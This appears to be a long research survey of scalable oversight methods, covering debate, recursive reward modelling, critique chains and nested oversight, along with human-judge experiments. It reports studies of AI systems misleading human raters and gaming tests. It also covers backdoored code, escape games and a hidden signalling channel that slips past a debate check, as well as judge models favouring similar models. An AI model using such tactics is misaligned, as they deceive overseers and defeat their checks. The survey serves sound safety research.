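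1. An honest Alice always reaches the last step with a true answer, so she wins with chance at least 1 − ε.
2. With chance at least 1/ρ^d, a dishonest Alice either fails a check on the way or ends up defending a false answer. In the second case the judge rules against her with chance at least 1 − ε.
3. A dishonest Alice therefore wins with chance at most 1 − (1 − ε)/ρ^d.
4. Honesty is sure to win more often if 1 − ε exceeds that figure, which simplifies to ε < 1/(ρ^d + 1).

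Della Penna's general condition gives a stricter limit. Here the truthful margin is 1/ρ^d, the payment has a range of 1 and there is no outside interest, so the condition requires ε to be below 1/(2ρ^d). With ρ = 4, the two limits are:

| Levels | Least chance of catching a lie | Error allowed by the direct calculation | Error allowed by the general condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 20% | 12.5% |
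| 2 | 1/16 | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The general condition is stricter because it allows for errors that raise a liar's chance of winning by the full ε. In this protocol, an error can help the liar only if she is defending a false answer at the end, and in the worst case for the judge that happens in one in ρ^d debates.

Both limits treat all mistakes alike, but rejecting a true answer does much more harm than accepting a false one. Let α be the chance that the judge rejects a true final answer, and β the chance that it accepts a false one. The same steps show that honesty is sure to pay if

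α < (1 − β)/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, suppose Alice can persuade the judge to accept half of all false answers. She still does better by being honest if the judge rejects fewer than 0.78% of true ones. If the judge rejects 2% of true answers, that is no longer guaranteed, even if the judge never accepts a false one. In the worst case, a lying Alice reaches the end with a true answer 63 times out of 64, so she seldom has to fool the judge. Bob's persuasiveness is therefore the greater danger, because he gains when the judge doubts a true answer.

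The limits also assume that the judge doubts the true answers in an honest argument but never those in a dishonest one. If the judge instead errs at random with probability ε on every sub-claim, the liar also loses some debates she would otherwise have won. Honesty's advantage is then at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^d, which is positive for any ε below 50%. The strict limits in the table matter when the judge's mistakes depend on which argument it has heard. A designer can weaken that dependence by having someone who hasn't read the debate judge the last sub-claim, although the debaters still influence how it is worded.

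### Repeating the debate

In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is sure to win all 293 debates only if the judge never errs. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true answers, she wins them all about 5% of the time. If the judge also accepts 1% of false answers, a liar wins them all at most 1% of the time. When both error rates are 2%, an honest Alice wins them all 0.3% of the time, while a liar can do so up to 1.1% of the time. Repetition doesn't change the limit on ε, because whichever strategy is more likely to win one debate is also more likely to win all of them.

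The designer could count Alice's losses instead of relying on a single one. At an error rate of 1%, an honest Alice loses at most 1% of debates and a dishonest Alice loses at least 1.55%. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes about 9,000 debates. Counting losses does not change the limit on ε, because above that limit an honest Alice can lose more often than a dishonest one.

Repeating only the last judgment takes much less work. If each judge errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three errs 0.7% of the time, which is low enough for three levels. For five levels, a majority of seven errs about 0.02% of the time. But adding judges does not correct a mistake that they all make.

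### Mistakes that a debater can find

The goal in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is a debate protocol that can handle errors on a small fraction of questions when nobody knows which questions they are. The protocol's designer decides whether to use counterarguments, when to consult the human and how to train the judges. The post presents this approach as a partial remedy and raises the question of which distribution of questions the fraction should refer to.

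That last question matters because debaters choose questions strategically. Suppose a judge is consistently wrong about 2% of sub-claims, scattered independently. If an argument is split into 99 sub-claims, there is about an 86% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one. In the original form of debate, the opponent chooses which sub-claim to dispute, so a dishonest opponent who knows where the judge errs can defeat an honest argument of this size most of the time.

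In the newer protocol, Bob is supposed to draw a sub-claim at random, which ought to make it harder for him to exploit the judge's mistakes. But the proof that an honest Alice always wins holds even if Bob ignores this rule, because his choice can't hurt her when the judge is infallible. With a fallible judge, he can choose the question that the judge gets wrong. The designer should therefore use public random numbers to make the draw, with the same weights, instead of leaving it to Bob. An honest Alice would then face one of the judge's mistakes about 2% of the time, if the mistakes are unrelated to the weights. With ρ = 4, that is within the limit for two levels but not for three.

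Random draws also limit how much a dishonest Alice gains from a few scattered mistakes by the judge. In the earlier example, she claims that 60 of 90 papers support a statistical assumption, but at least 15 of the 60 don't. If the judge would wrongly accept two of those 15, Bob's chance of exposing her falls from 25% to 22%. If all 15 rely on the same flawed survey and the judge can't see the flaw, Bob's chance falls to zero, even though the sensitivity calculation counts 15 separate lies.

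*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate and similar protocols lack a good way to combine correlated evidence, and identifies this as an open problem. It argues that the problem will probably be worse for research done by AI systems, because shared weights, data and training may make their outputs more correlated than the work of different people.

The theorems provide no way to detect a consistently mistaken judge, because they define the truth of a final sub-claim as the oracle's answer. In complexity theory, a proof *relativises* if it still works when every party has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Holland and colleagues cite a 2025 post by Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, *The need to relativise in debate*, for the requirement that oversight protocols have this property. A theorem with this property can cover human judgment without a formal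 description of how people think, but it also remains valid when the oracle is biased. If people consistently misread a certain kind of study, the "honest" debater in the theorem is the one who predicts their misreadings, and the debate reaches the conclusions that follow from them.

### Choosing a winner without weighing the arguments

A judge who is easily swayed can commit to a rule for choosing the winner before hearing either side. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study rules that name a winner for every pair of arguments the two sides might present. In their model, the facts limit which arguments each side can make, and each side wants only to win.

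In their main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were more often followed by higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 were followed by one result and 8 by the other, but the politician doesn't know which result was more common and has no time to study them all. Two economists with opposite loyalties know every case. Each must submit four cases that support their side, and the politician checks only those eight. Both economists can easily find four, so the politician can't tell from the cases which side has more.

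The economists do differ in how many sets of four cases they can submit. The one with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, while the one with 8 can form only 70. Suppose the politician publishes a random ranking of all these sets and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with fewer cases then wins only 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% if each had to submit a single case. Asking for four cases therefore makes the difference in evidence much easier to detect.

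A more elaborate rule does better if the economists know each other's evidence. The politician marks each possible set at random with a chance of about 0.45%. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner for every pair of marked sets. The stronger side has about 162 marked sets on average and the weaker side 0.3, so the stronger side can almost always find a marked set that beats everything its rival has. Heckett and Conitzer show that the error can be below 0.004%.

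Eloquence makes no difference under these rules, because the politician has already decided how to respond to each submission. But the rules depend on the politician's ability to reject false evidence. If the weaker economist could pass off eight additional cases as genuine, it would have 1,820 possible sets of four instead of 70, and the ranking rule would pick it 4.8% of the time instead of 0.2%. Asking for four cases increases the advantage of having more evidence, whether or not that evidence is genuine. An AI system that can invent convincing evidence at will could create as many sets as it needed.

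More genuine evidence isn't always better either. Suppose each debater holds one card from rock, paper and scissors, and the one who should win always holds the card that beats the other. The ordinary rules of the game then choose correctly every time. But if the deserving debater holds all three cards and can't see the opponent's card, Heckett and Conitzer prove that every possible rule picks the wrong winner at least one time in six, because the deserving debater doesn't know which card to play.

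A good rule can also be hard to find. Deciding whether a perfect one exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, although checking how often a given rule errs is easy. The judge must also be able to commit to the rule, because a judge who reads both submissions and then picks the more convincing one is no longer using it.

### When debate tells the judge nothing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model debate as *cheap talk*, in which debaters can send any message, true or false, without penalty. Each debater wants the judge to choose its assigned side. They prove that this game always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the right answer. In that equilibrium, even an ideal judge does no better than it would alone.

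Suppose each debater declares that their own side is certainly right, whatever the truth is. A sensible judge ignores these declarations because they contain no information about the truth, so neither debater can gain by saying something else. The problem remains if the judge reacts to rhetoric. The debaters' rewards then depend on which words persuade the judge and not on the truth, so any pair of strategies in equilibrium when the answer is yes is also in equilibrium when it is no.

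This argument fails once the judge can check something. In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, Bob says an expedited passport takes two weeks. If Alice can ask the judge to phone the passport office, Bob's statement helps him only if it is true. Quotations the judge can look up and the final sub-claims in the debate theorems have the same effect. The debater on the right side can then say something its opponent can't simply copy.

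Chen and colleagues describe their result as a worst case that is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped the judge, including those of Kenton and colleagues in 2024. Competing debaters can end up in the useless equilibrium but won't necessarily do so, which means that competition alone doesn't guarantee that debate will help the judge.

Their ranking of kinds of debate is less convincing. They conclude that collaborative debate is at least as good as competitive debate, but they rate competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and collaborative debate by its best. The collaborative debaters also earn a reward for how much their messages reveal about the true answer. A designer can't calculate that reward from the judge's verdict. It requires a label that the debaters don't influence, and a designer who had one could score the debaters on it directly.

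Economists studied how evidence differs from cheap talk long before AI debate. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) considered interested parties who can withhold facts but can't fake them. If the parties' interests conflict strongly enough, one of them will always want to reveal whatever the other hides, so even an unsophisticated judge can reach the right decision. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) studied two experts who can say anything. Consulting both helps when they are biased in opposite directions. When they are biased in the same direction, consulting both reveals no more than consulting the less biased one alone.

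Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) gave a reason to hire advocates even when a neutral investigator is available. If the investigator's pay depends on the decision, finding evidence for both sides can leave the decision unchanged, so the extra effort earns nothing. With two advocates, each has a reason to search for evidence for its own side. The same pay also gives each advocate a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the scheme works best when the opponent can find that evidence too.

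### When a few checks mislead

Checking facts makes debate informative, but a judge who can check only a few may do worse than one who checks none. Suppose one AI reviewer says a code change can delete customer records when two people save at the same time. Another says the change is fine because it passes all the tests. The judge checks the tests, sees that they pass and sides with the second reviewer, although none of the tests involves two people saving at once. Or the first reviewer might describe a real bug but give the wrong line number, so the judge finds nothing on that line and dismisses the whole warning.

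Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose the judge would be right 80% of the time from the arguments alone. Instead, it checks one statement, equally likely to come from either side, and rules for the side that made it if it holds up and against that side otherwise. The honest side's statements hold up 90% of the time and the dishonest side's 70%, because the dishonest side mostly sticks to irrelevant facts. The judge is then right 90% of the time when it checks the honest side but only 30% when it checks the dishonest side, or 60% overall.

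The fault lies in how the judge uses the result. A judge who gave each check its proper weight would do no worse on average with more information, provided the debaters argued as before. The recursive protocols avoid part of the problem because everyone agrees at the start on how the sub-claims combine to support the conclusion, so the judge doesn't have to decide afterwards whether a confirmed fact matters. In a free-form debate the judge has to make that decision, and a liar can exploit this by filling the transcript with statements that would pass a check.

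### Penalties for a defeated argument

Debate is usually zero-sum, which can encourage a debater who has lost the argument to keep making things up. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, proposes a different scoring rule. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and loses 2 if the opponent then rebuts it. Conceding scores 0, and the debate stops at random or when neither side has more to say.

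Suppose a statement convinces the judge, and the opponent then defeats it with probability s. The debater's expected payoff is 1 − 2s, so speaking is better than conceding only if s is below one half. Under a zero-sum version, with a penalty of 1, the expected payoff would be 1 − s, so trying a lie would always be better than conceding unless the opponent was certain to expose it.

The larger penalty works well when the truth is much easier to defend than a lie. If an opponent can defeat a lie 80% of the time, the liar loses 0.6 points on average. If a false rebuttal can defeat a true statement only 30% of the time, a debater who makes the true statement gains 0.4 points on average. But a penalty large enough to deter lies can also deter honest objections. If false rebuttals succeed 60% of the time, a debater expects to lose 0.2 points by exposing a lie, so it concedes and the lie goes unchallenged.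 Under the zero-sum version, it would expect to gain 0.4 points and would object.

The essay quotes Vojtech Kovarik, who defends zero-sum rewards for a related reason. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's argument that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but not if it makes both sides lose. More generally, any reward that two debaters can increase together gives them a reason to overlook each other's mistakes.

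A commenter on the essay raised a more fundamental objection. If every argument, true or false, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, no score based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because the debaters would see the same pattern of success and failure whether or not they told the truth. The essay's author accepted this and added a note conceding that the case for non-zero-sum scoring was weak. The author still hopes that training will favour honesty because true rebuttals are easier to find than false ones.

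At the other extreme, a liar eventually runs out of convincing rebuttals. If the debate lasts that long, the honest side has the last word and zero-sum scoring is enough. The penalty therefore matters mainly between these extremes, and choosing it well requires knowing how often false rebuttals fool the judge. A penalty of 2 helps if they succeed less than half the time against every true statement, even the hardest to explain.

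### Winning honestly while conveying something else

A debater can influence what else the judge believes even when the verdict is right and every statement is true. Holland and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater could prove it in several ways, but it chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may be more inclined to blame the maintenance crew.

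Holland and colleagues separate the *task objective*, here winning the debate, from a *latent objective*, any other effect the debater wants. The debater maximises the task objective plus λ times the latent objective, where λ is how much it cares about the latent objective, while keeping its chance of winning acceptably high. The truthful margin in Della Penna's condition is zero between two winning arguments, so even a tiny outside interest can determine which one the debater uses. Paying more for a correct verdict doesn't help, because both arguments earn the same pay.

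A valid answer can reveal extra information even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a program has four bugs, three of them in one module, and a reviewer has to report only one. A reviewer that searches at random will report a bug in the worse module 75% of the time, so the report is also some evidence of where most of the bugs are. A reviewer that wanted to cast suspicion on a particular module could search there first, and its report would still be correct.

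Holland and colleagues measure the effect using the small shifts in stated probabilities that doubly-efficient debate tolerates. Alice adds an amount Δ to every probability if the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question is yes, and subtracts it if the answer is no. For the least sensitive arguments (K = 1), shifts below 1/2,400 change her chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points.

The amount she reveals is at least proportional to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until she has revealed the whole answer. With a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. The paper's theorem proves this rate, although its discussion gives the faster rate of ΔT, which would reach 1 after 2,400 rounds. The slower rate agrees with ordinary statistics, since detecting a coin's bias of Δ takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/Δ². The channel is therefore very slow, but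 doubly-efficient debate is meant for computations long enough to make it usable.

To fix this, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last W rounds as well as the error in a single round. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift. With this check, an Alice who shifts her answers by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3 in 5. The protocol's precision setting, d, is 150 when K = 1. At that setting, a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400, and catching one a tenth as large takes 25,600 rounds.

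The check greatly increases the judge's work. The published rules require 20 million samples for one disputed answer, so a window of 256 rounds would take about 5 billion if every round needed that many.

The check also catches only shifts in a consistent direction. Alice could raise her probabilities in odd rounds and lower them in even rounds to signal yes, and do the opposite to signal no. Over 256 rounds the shifts would cancel, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps hidden information out of the transcript.

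## Recursive oversight and how errors pass between levels

In debate, a person judges the last sub-claim alone. Recursive oversight gives that person AI assistants trained on the person's earlier verdicts. With their help, the person can judge work that would otherwise be too long or too technical. The verdict on a new system depends partly on older systems that may have learned the judge's mistakes, and sometimes on copies of the new system.

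### Learning from a person helped by copies

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. One round works as follows:

1. A person gets a question that is too big to answer alone, such as which of two transit designs is better, and breaks it into smaller questions about usefulness, cost and risk.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
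3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give the combined answer directly. The next round uses copies of the improved model.

The copies advise the person, and the combined answer becomes the model's label. The model therefore influences its own label, but this gives it little advantage, because training only scores how well it predicts an answer that is already fixed. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the combined answers and training the model to maximise it. The model's reward would then depend on the approval of a person whom its own copies advise.

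One of their test tasks, finding the shortest route through a network, shows how circular the label can be. To label the first stop on a route, the procedure asks the model for that stop and compares its answer with a second candidate, which is sometimes a random neighbour of the starting point. It also asks the model for the distances used in the comparison, so most of the information in the label comes from the model. The procedure can still correct mistakes because the basic facts it looks up, such as whether two points are adjacent, are always right.

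A hand-written program took the person's place in all five test tasks. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth, because answering a deeper question requires several correct answers from the level below. For example, one task involves repeating a shuffle up to 63 times, and repeating it 32 times is the same as doing 16 double shuffles. If the model had an independent 99% chance of getting each double shuffle right, it would get all 16 right 85% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how human mistakes would spread, because the program always did the person's part correctly.

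*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that uses the same arrangement for supervision, in which the person overseeing the model has access to that model.

### Rewards from assisted ratings

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described *recursive reward modelling*, in which AI systems earn rewards. A *reward model* learns from a user's feedback to predict how the user would rate an agent's behaviour.

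1. The user rates a first agent on a simple task. A reward model learns from the ratings, and its scores become the agent's reward.
2. The first agent helps the user rate a second agent on a harder task.
3. A reward model learns from these assisted ratings, and its scores become the second agent's reward.
4. The second agent helps the user rate a third, and so on.

In one of the paper's examples, the second agent writes a fantasy novel. Assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose so the user doesn't have to read the whole book. Like the novelist, the assistants earn rewards through the user's ratings of their work. If the user can't tell a faithful summary from a flattering one, the summariser may learn to flatter, and the novelist may learn to write whatever produces a flattering summary.

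Leike and colleagues allow all the agents to share parameters or even be copies of one agent. The summariser would then be the same system as the novelist, so leaving the novelist's own report out of its label wouldn't make the label independent. A similar problem arises when one owner has several accounts.

A learned judge also becomes easier to exploit once it stops learning. The paper describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. Continued feedback from the user can correct this, but with each level the user leaves more of the evaluation to the assistants. If nobody evaluates some aspect of the work, the agent being trained can do anything there. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose what to check and another look for omissions.

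### When errors grow and when they fade

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from level to level. Whether they do depends on how each level uses the answers it receives. If each level preserves a correct judgment 90% of the time and never corrects a wrong one, about 73% (0.9³) of initially correct judgments remain correct after three levels.

Now suppose that each level above the first collects three answers from the level below and combines them by a fixed rule, but still turns a correct result into a wrong one 10% of the time.

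| Levels | Single chain | All three answers must be right | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 66% | 87% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 35% | almost 0% | 84% | 35% |

With the majority rule and independent errors, an accuracy of a at one level becomes 0.9(3a² − 2a³) at the next. As levels are added, accuracy approaches five-sixths if it starts above two-thirds, and falls towards zero if it starts below. So errors need not accumulate, even if every level is fallible.

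Identical errors remove this protection, because three copies that always agree are no better than one. Partly shared errors weaken it. If half of each helper's errors are shared by all three, the majority is right 94% of the time instead of 97%, before the next level adds its own errors. Adding more helpers can never raise this above 95%. When every helper must be right, shared errors help, because identical copies are all right 90% of the time, while independent helpers are all right only 73% of the time.

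A level can also correct mistakes made by the level below. If each level of the single chain corrects a wrong judgment with probability r, accuracy settles at r/(r + 0.1), which is 83% for r = 0.5 and 17% for r = 0.02. When an overseer has the same blind spot as the system below it, r is close to zero for the mistakes that blind spot causes.

### Critics who critique critics

Critique chains are meant to make errors easier to repair. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one. Two people answered a question, and a critic read both answers and gave their own answer. A second-order critic read both answers and two such critiques, then decided. A third-order critic also read two second-order critiques. In a training scheme, each critic's reward could depend on the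 next critic's verdict, but this study didn't train anyone on those verdicts.

The researchers recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees for five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. They compared each second-order critique with a majority vote among first-order critiques that took about the same total effort:

| Test | Single answer | Majority vote of critiques | Second-order critique |
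|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Second-order critics did much better than people answering alone, but their advantage over the vote was always less than three questions out of 64. Third-order critics beat the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 points in mathematics. This is weak evidence that each level adds anything beyond extra effort.

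Next, people judged chains in which one model wrote the answers and all the critiques. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and hard mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% when they critiqued its answers, 70% when they judged its critiques and 66% one level higher. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four combinations of model and subject. The study left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which removed the mistakes that every copy of the model would make. Those mistakes are the most likely to survive a chain of the model's own critiques.

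When models did all the judging, they rarely corrected a mistake that both of their inputs shared. On hard questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read two wrong inputs gave the right answer 1% to 2% of the time at every level. A Gemma model did so 14% of the time at the first level and 3% at the third. When one input was right and the other wrong, both models were right at best slightly more than half the time.

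These rates show how much a critic depends on disagreement between answers. Suppose two answers are each right 30% of the time. The Qwen model's rates imply that its critique is right 33% of the time if the answers' errors are independent, and 30% of the time if both answers are always right or wrong together.

### How many levels to use

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Estimates of how well several levels of oversight would work therefore come from simplified settings.

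Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They measured single steps in four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to defeat it, called the Houdini:

- In Mafia, five Guards talk and vote to find one hidden Houdini.
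- In Debate, a Guard judges a three-round debate between two Houdinis without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard has to say whether there is one.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while the Guard tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Under this system, borrowed from chess, a player rated 400 points above its opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

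For several steps, they multiplied the Guards' chances of winning each one. Let G be the general rating gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and A the Guard's rating advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. If both roles improve equally with general ability, the chance that all n steps succeed is

[1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives:

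| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 64.6% |

Adding a step makes each game easier for the Guard but creates another chance to fail. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is always best.

Engels and colleagues use the measured ratings to estimate that, at a gap of 400 points, oversight with the best number of steps succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's success rate is much higher only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The best number of steps grew with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code, where two steps were best for medium gaps and one for large gaps. Stronger Houdinis won more often in that game because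 more of their backdoors worked, not because Guards found the working ones harder to spot.

These percentages are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. The researchers also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, and tested only single steps. They acknowledge that errors in one step might affect another. If two steps each succeed 60% of the time, both succeed 36% of the time if they are independent, but 60% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Dependence could also make oversight worse, because a model that has got past one Guard might be a poor Guard itself. A single rating per role also can't represent a Guard that is unusually lenient towards models closely related to it.

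### Whether levels can be independent

Using models from different companies makes their errors less alike, but still far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

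When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a related result, that a model taking advice adopts more errors from a source whose mistakes resemble its own than from one that is wrong equally often but in less similar ways.

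Similarity between models also biases ratings. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

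Rewards can also favor wrong answers when the overseer is weaker than the model it judges. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge's own answers are used as the answer key, it underrates models more accurate than itself. A stronger model can then get a higher reward by predicting the judge's answers than by telling the truth, like the employee who guesses the boss's estimate. Doing so passes the judge's mistakes to the next level of oversight.

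Copies of a model with the same weights can differ in how leniently they judge its work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write software patches and then rate them. When a model rated its patches in a new conversation, it scored a correct patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it rated them later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it rated them in the same reply. Telling the model that it had written the patch didn't produce the bias by itself, and extra reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. A developer can easily reduce the bias by having the model rate its patch in a new conversation, but the copy there still has the same gaps in its knowledge. The bias was much weaker when models rated other models' patches, so tests that use those patches would largely miss it.

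Errors can also build up when a model provides its own training signal. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, largely without outside labels. They used 108 models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave in various ways. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) but increased the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

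*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a more worrying case, in which a model served as its own teacher. Over repeated rounds of training, it became highly compliant with harmful requests. Ordinary training on the model's own answers didn't have this effect, so the researchers attribute it to the recursive procedure. The model's scores on unrelated tests of instruction following and mathematics didn't fall, so a developer who checked only general ability between rounds would have missed the problem.

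## Experiments with human judges

When the models overseeing another model share its blind spots, perhaps only a person can catch its mistakes. Experiments with human judges measure how often people catch them, and some also test whether an adviser wins more often when it argues for the truth.

### Training a model on approval

In the simplest arrangement, a single adviser earns its reward from a person's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) approximated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small Llama model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a small coding model to write programs. Constant human ratings would have cost too much, so the reward for story answers came from models trained on human judgments. The reward for programs came from running only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot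 study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. They also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
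|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled code that passed the tests people thought to try. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the resulting model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

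Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training program had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed both faults, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Training on the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings, but they found that about a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

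The original study's first author replied that withholding the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

A reward model that isn't given the story has almost no basis for scoring a true answer above a false one. The truthful margin is then close to zero, so a model can raise its reward only by sounding better. The story results therefore show what training does when the judge can't check anything, and they probably overstate the effect of ordinary approval training. The human results still matter because the human judges did have the story. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes.

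### How well one adviser can sell a falsehood

A more direct test compares how well an adviser persuades people of the truth with how well it persuades them of a falsehood. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser assigned to argue for one answer. In the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The fifth conversation tested how much people had come to rely on their advisers.

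When people learned the correct answer after every conversation, they followed the previously reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Truth had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. In a separate comparison with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

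If true and false arguments move people equally, then under the formula from the first section, truth's advantage depends only on the judge's unaided accuracy. Students who tried out the questions beforehand were right 47% of the time on average, so the true answer would trail the false one by 6 points. On the hardest question, about a canoe, they were right 19% of the time, and the gap would be 62 points. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these figures apply to cases where an adviser that can choose what to argue has most to gain from lying, rather than to ordinary advice.

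Feedback protected people well in this experiment, but an overseer often won't have the correct answers to give.

### Debate about a hidden text

The early debate experiments with human judges gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue both sides. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the honest ones must have persuaded judges 88% of the time, so telling the truth worked better on average even without an opponent.

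With AI debaters, judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% accurate in consultancy, and the difference was not significant. The AI consultants of 2023 were bad at defending wrong answers, so an opponent in debate had less to expose.

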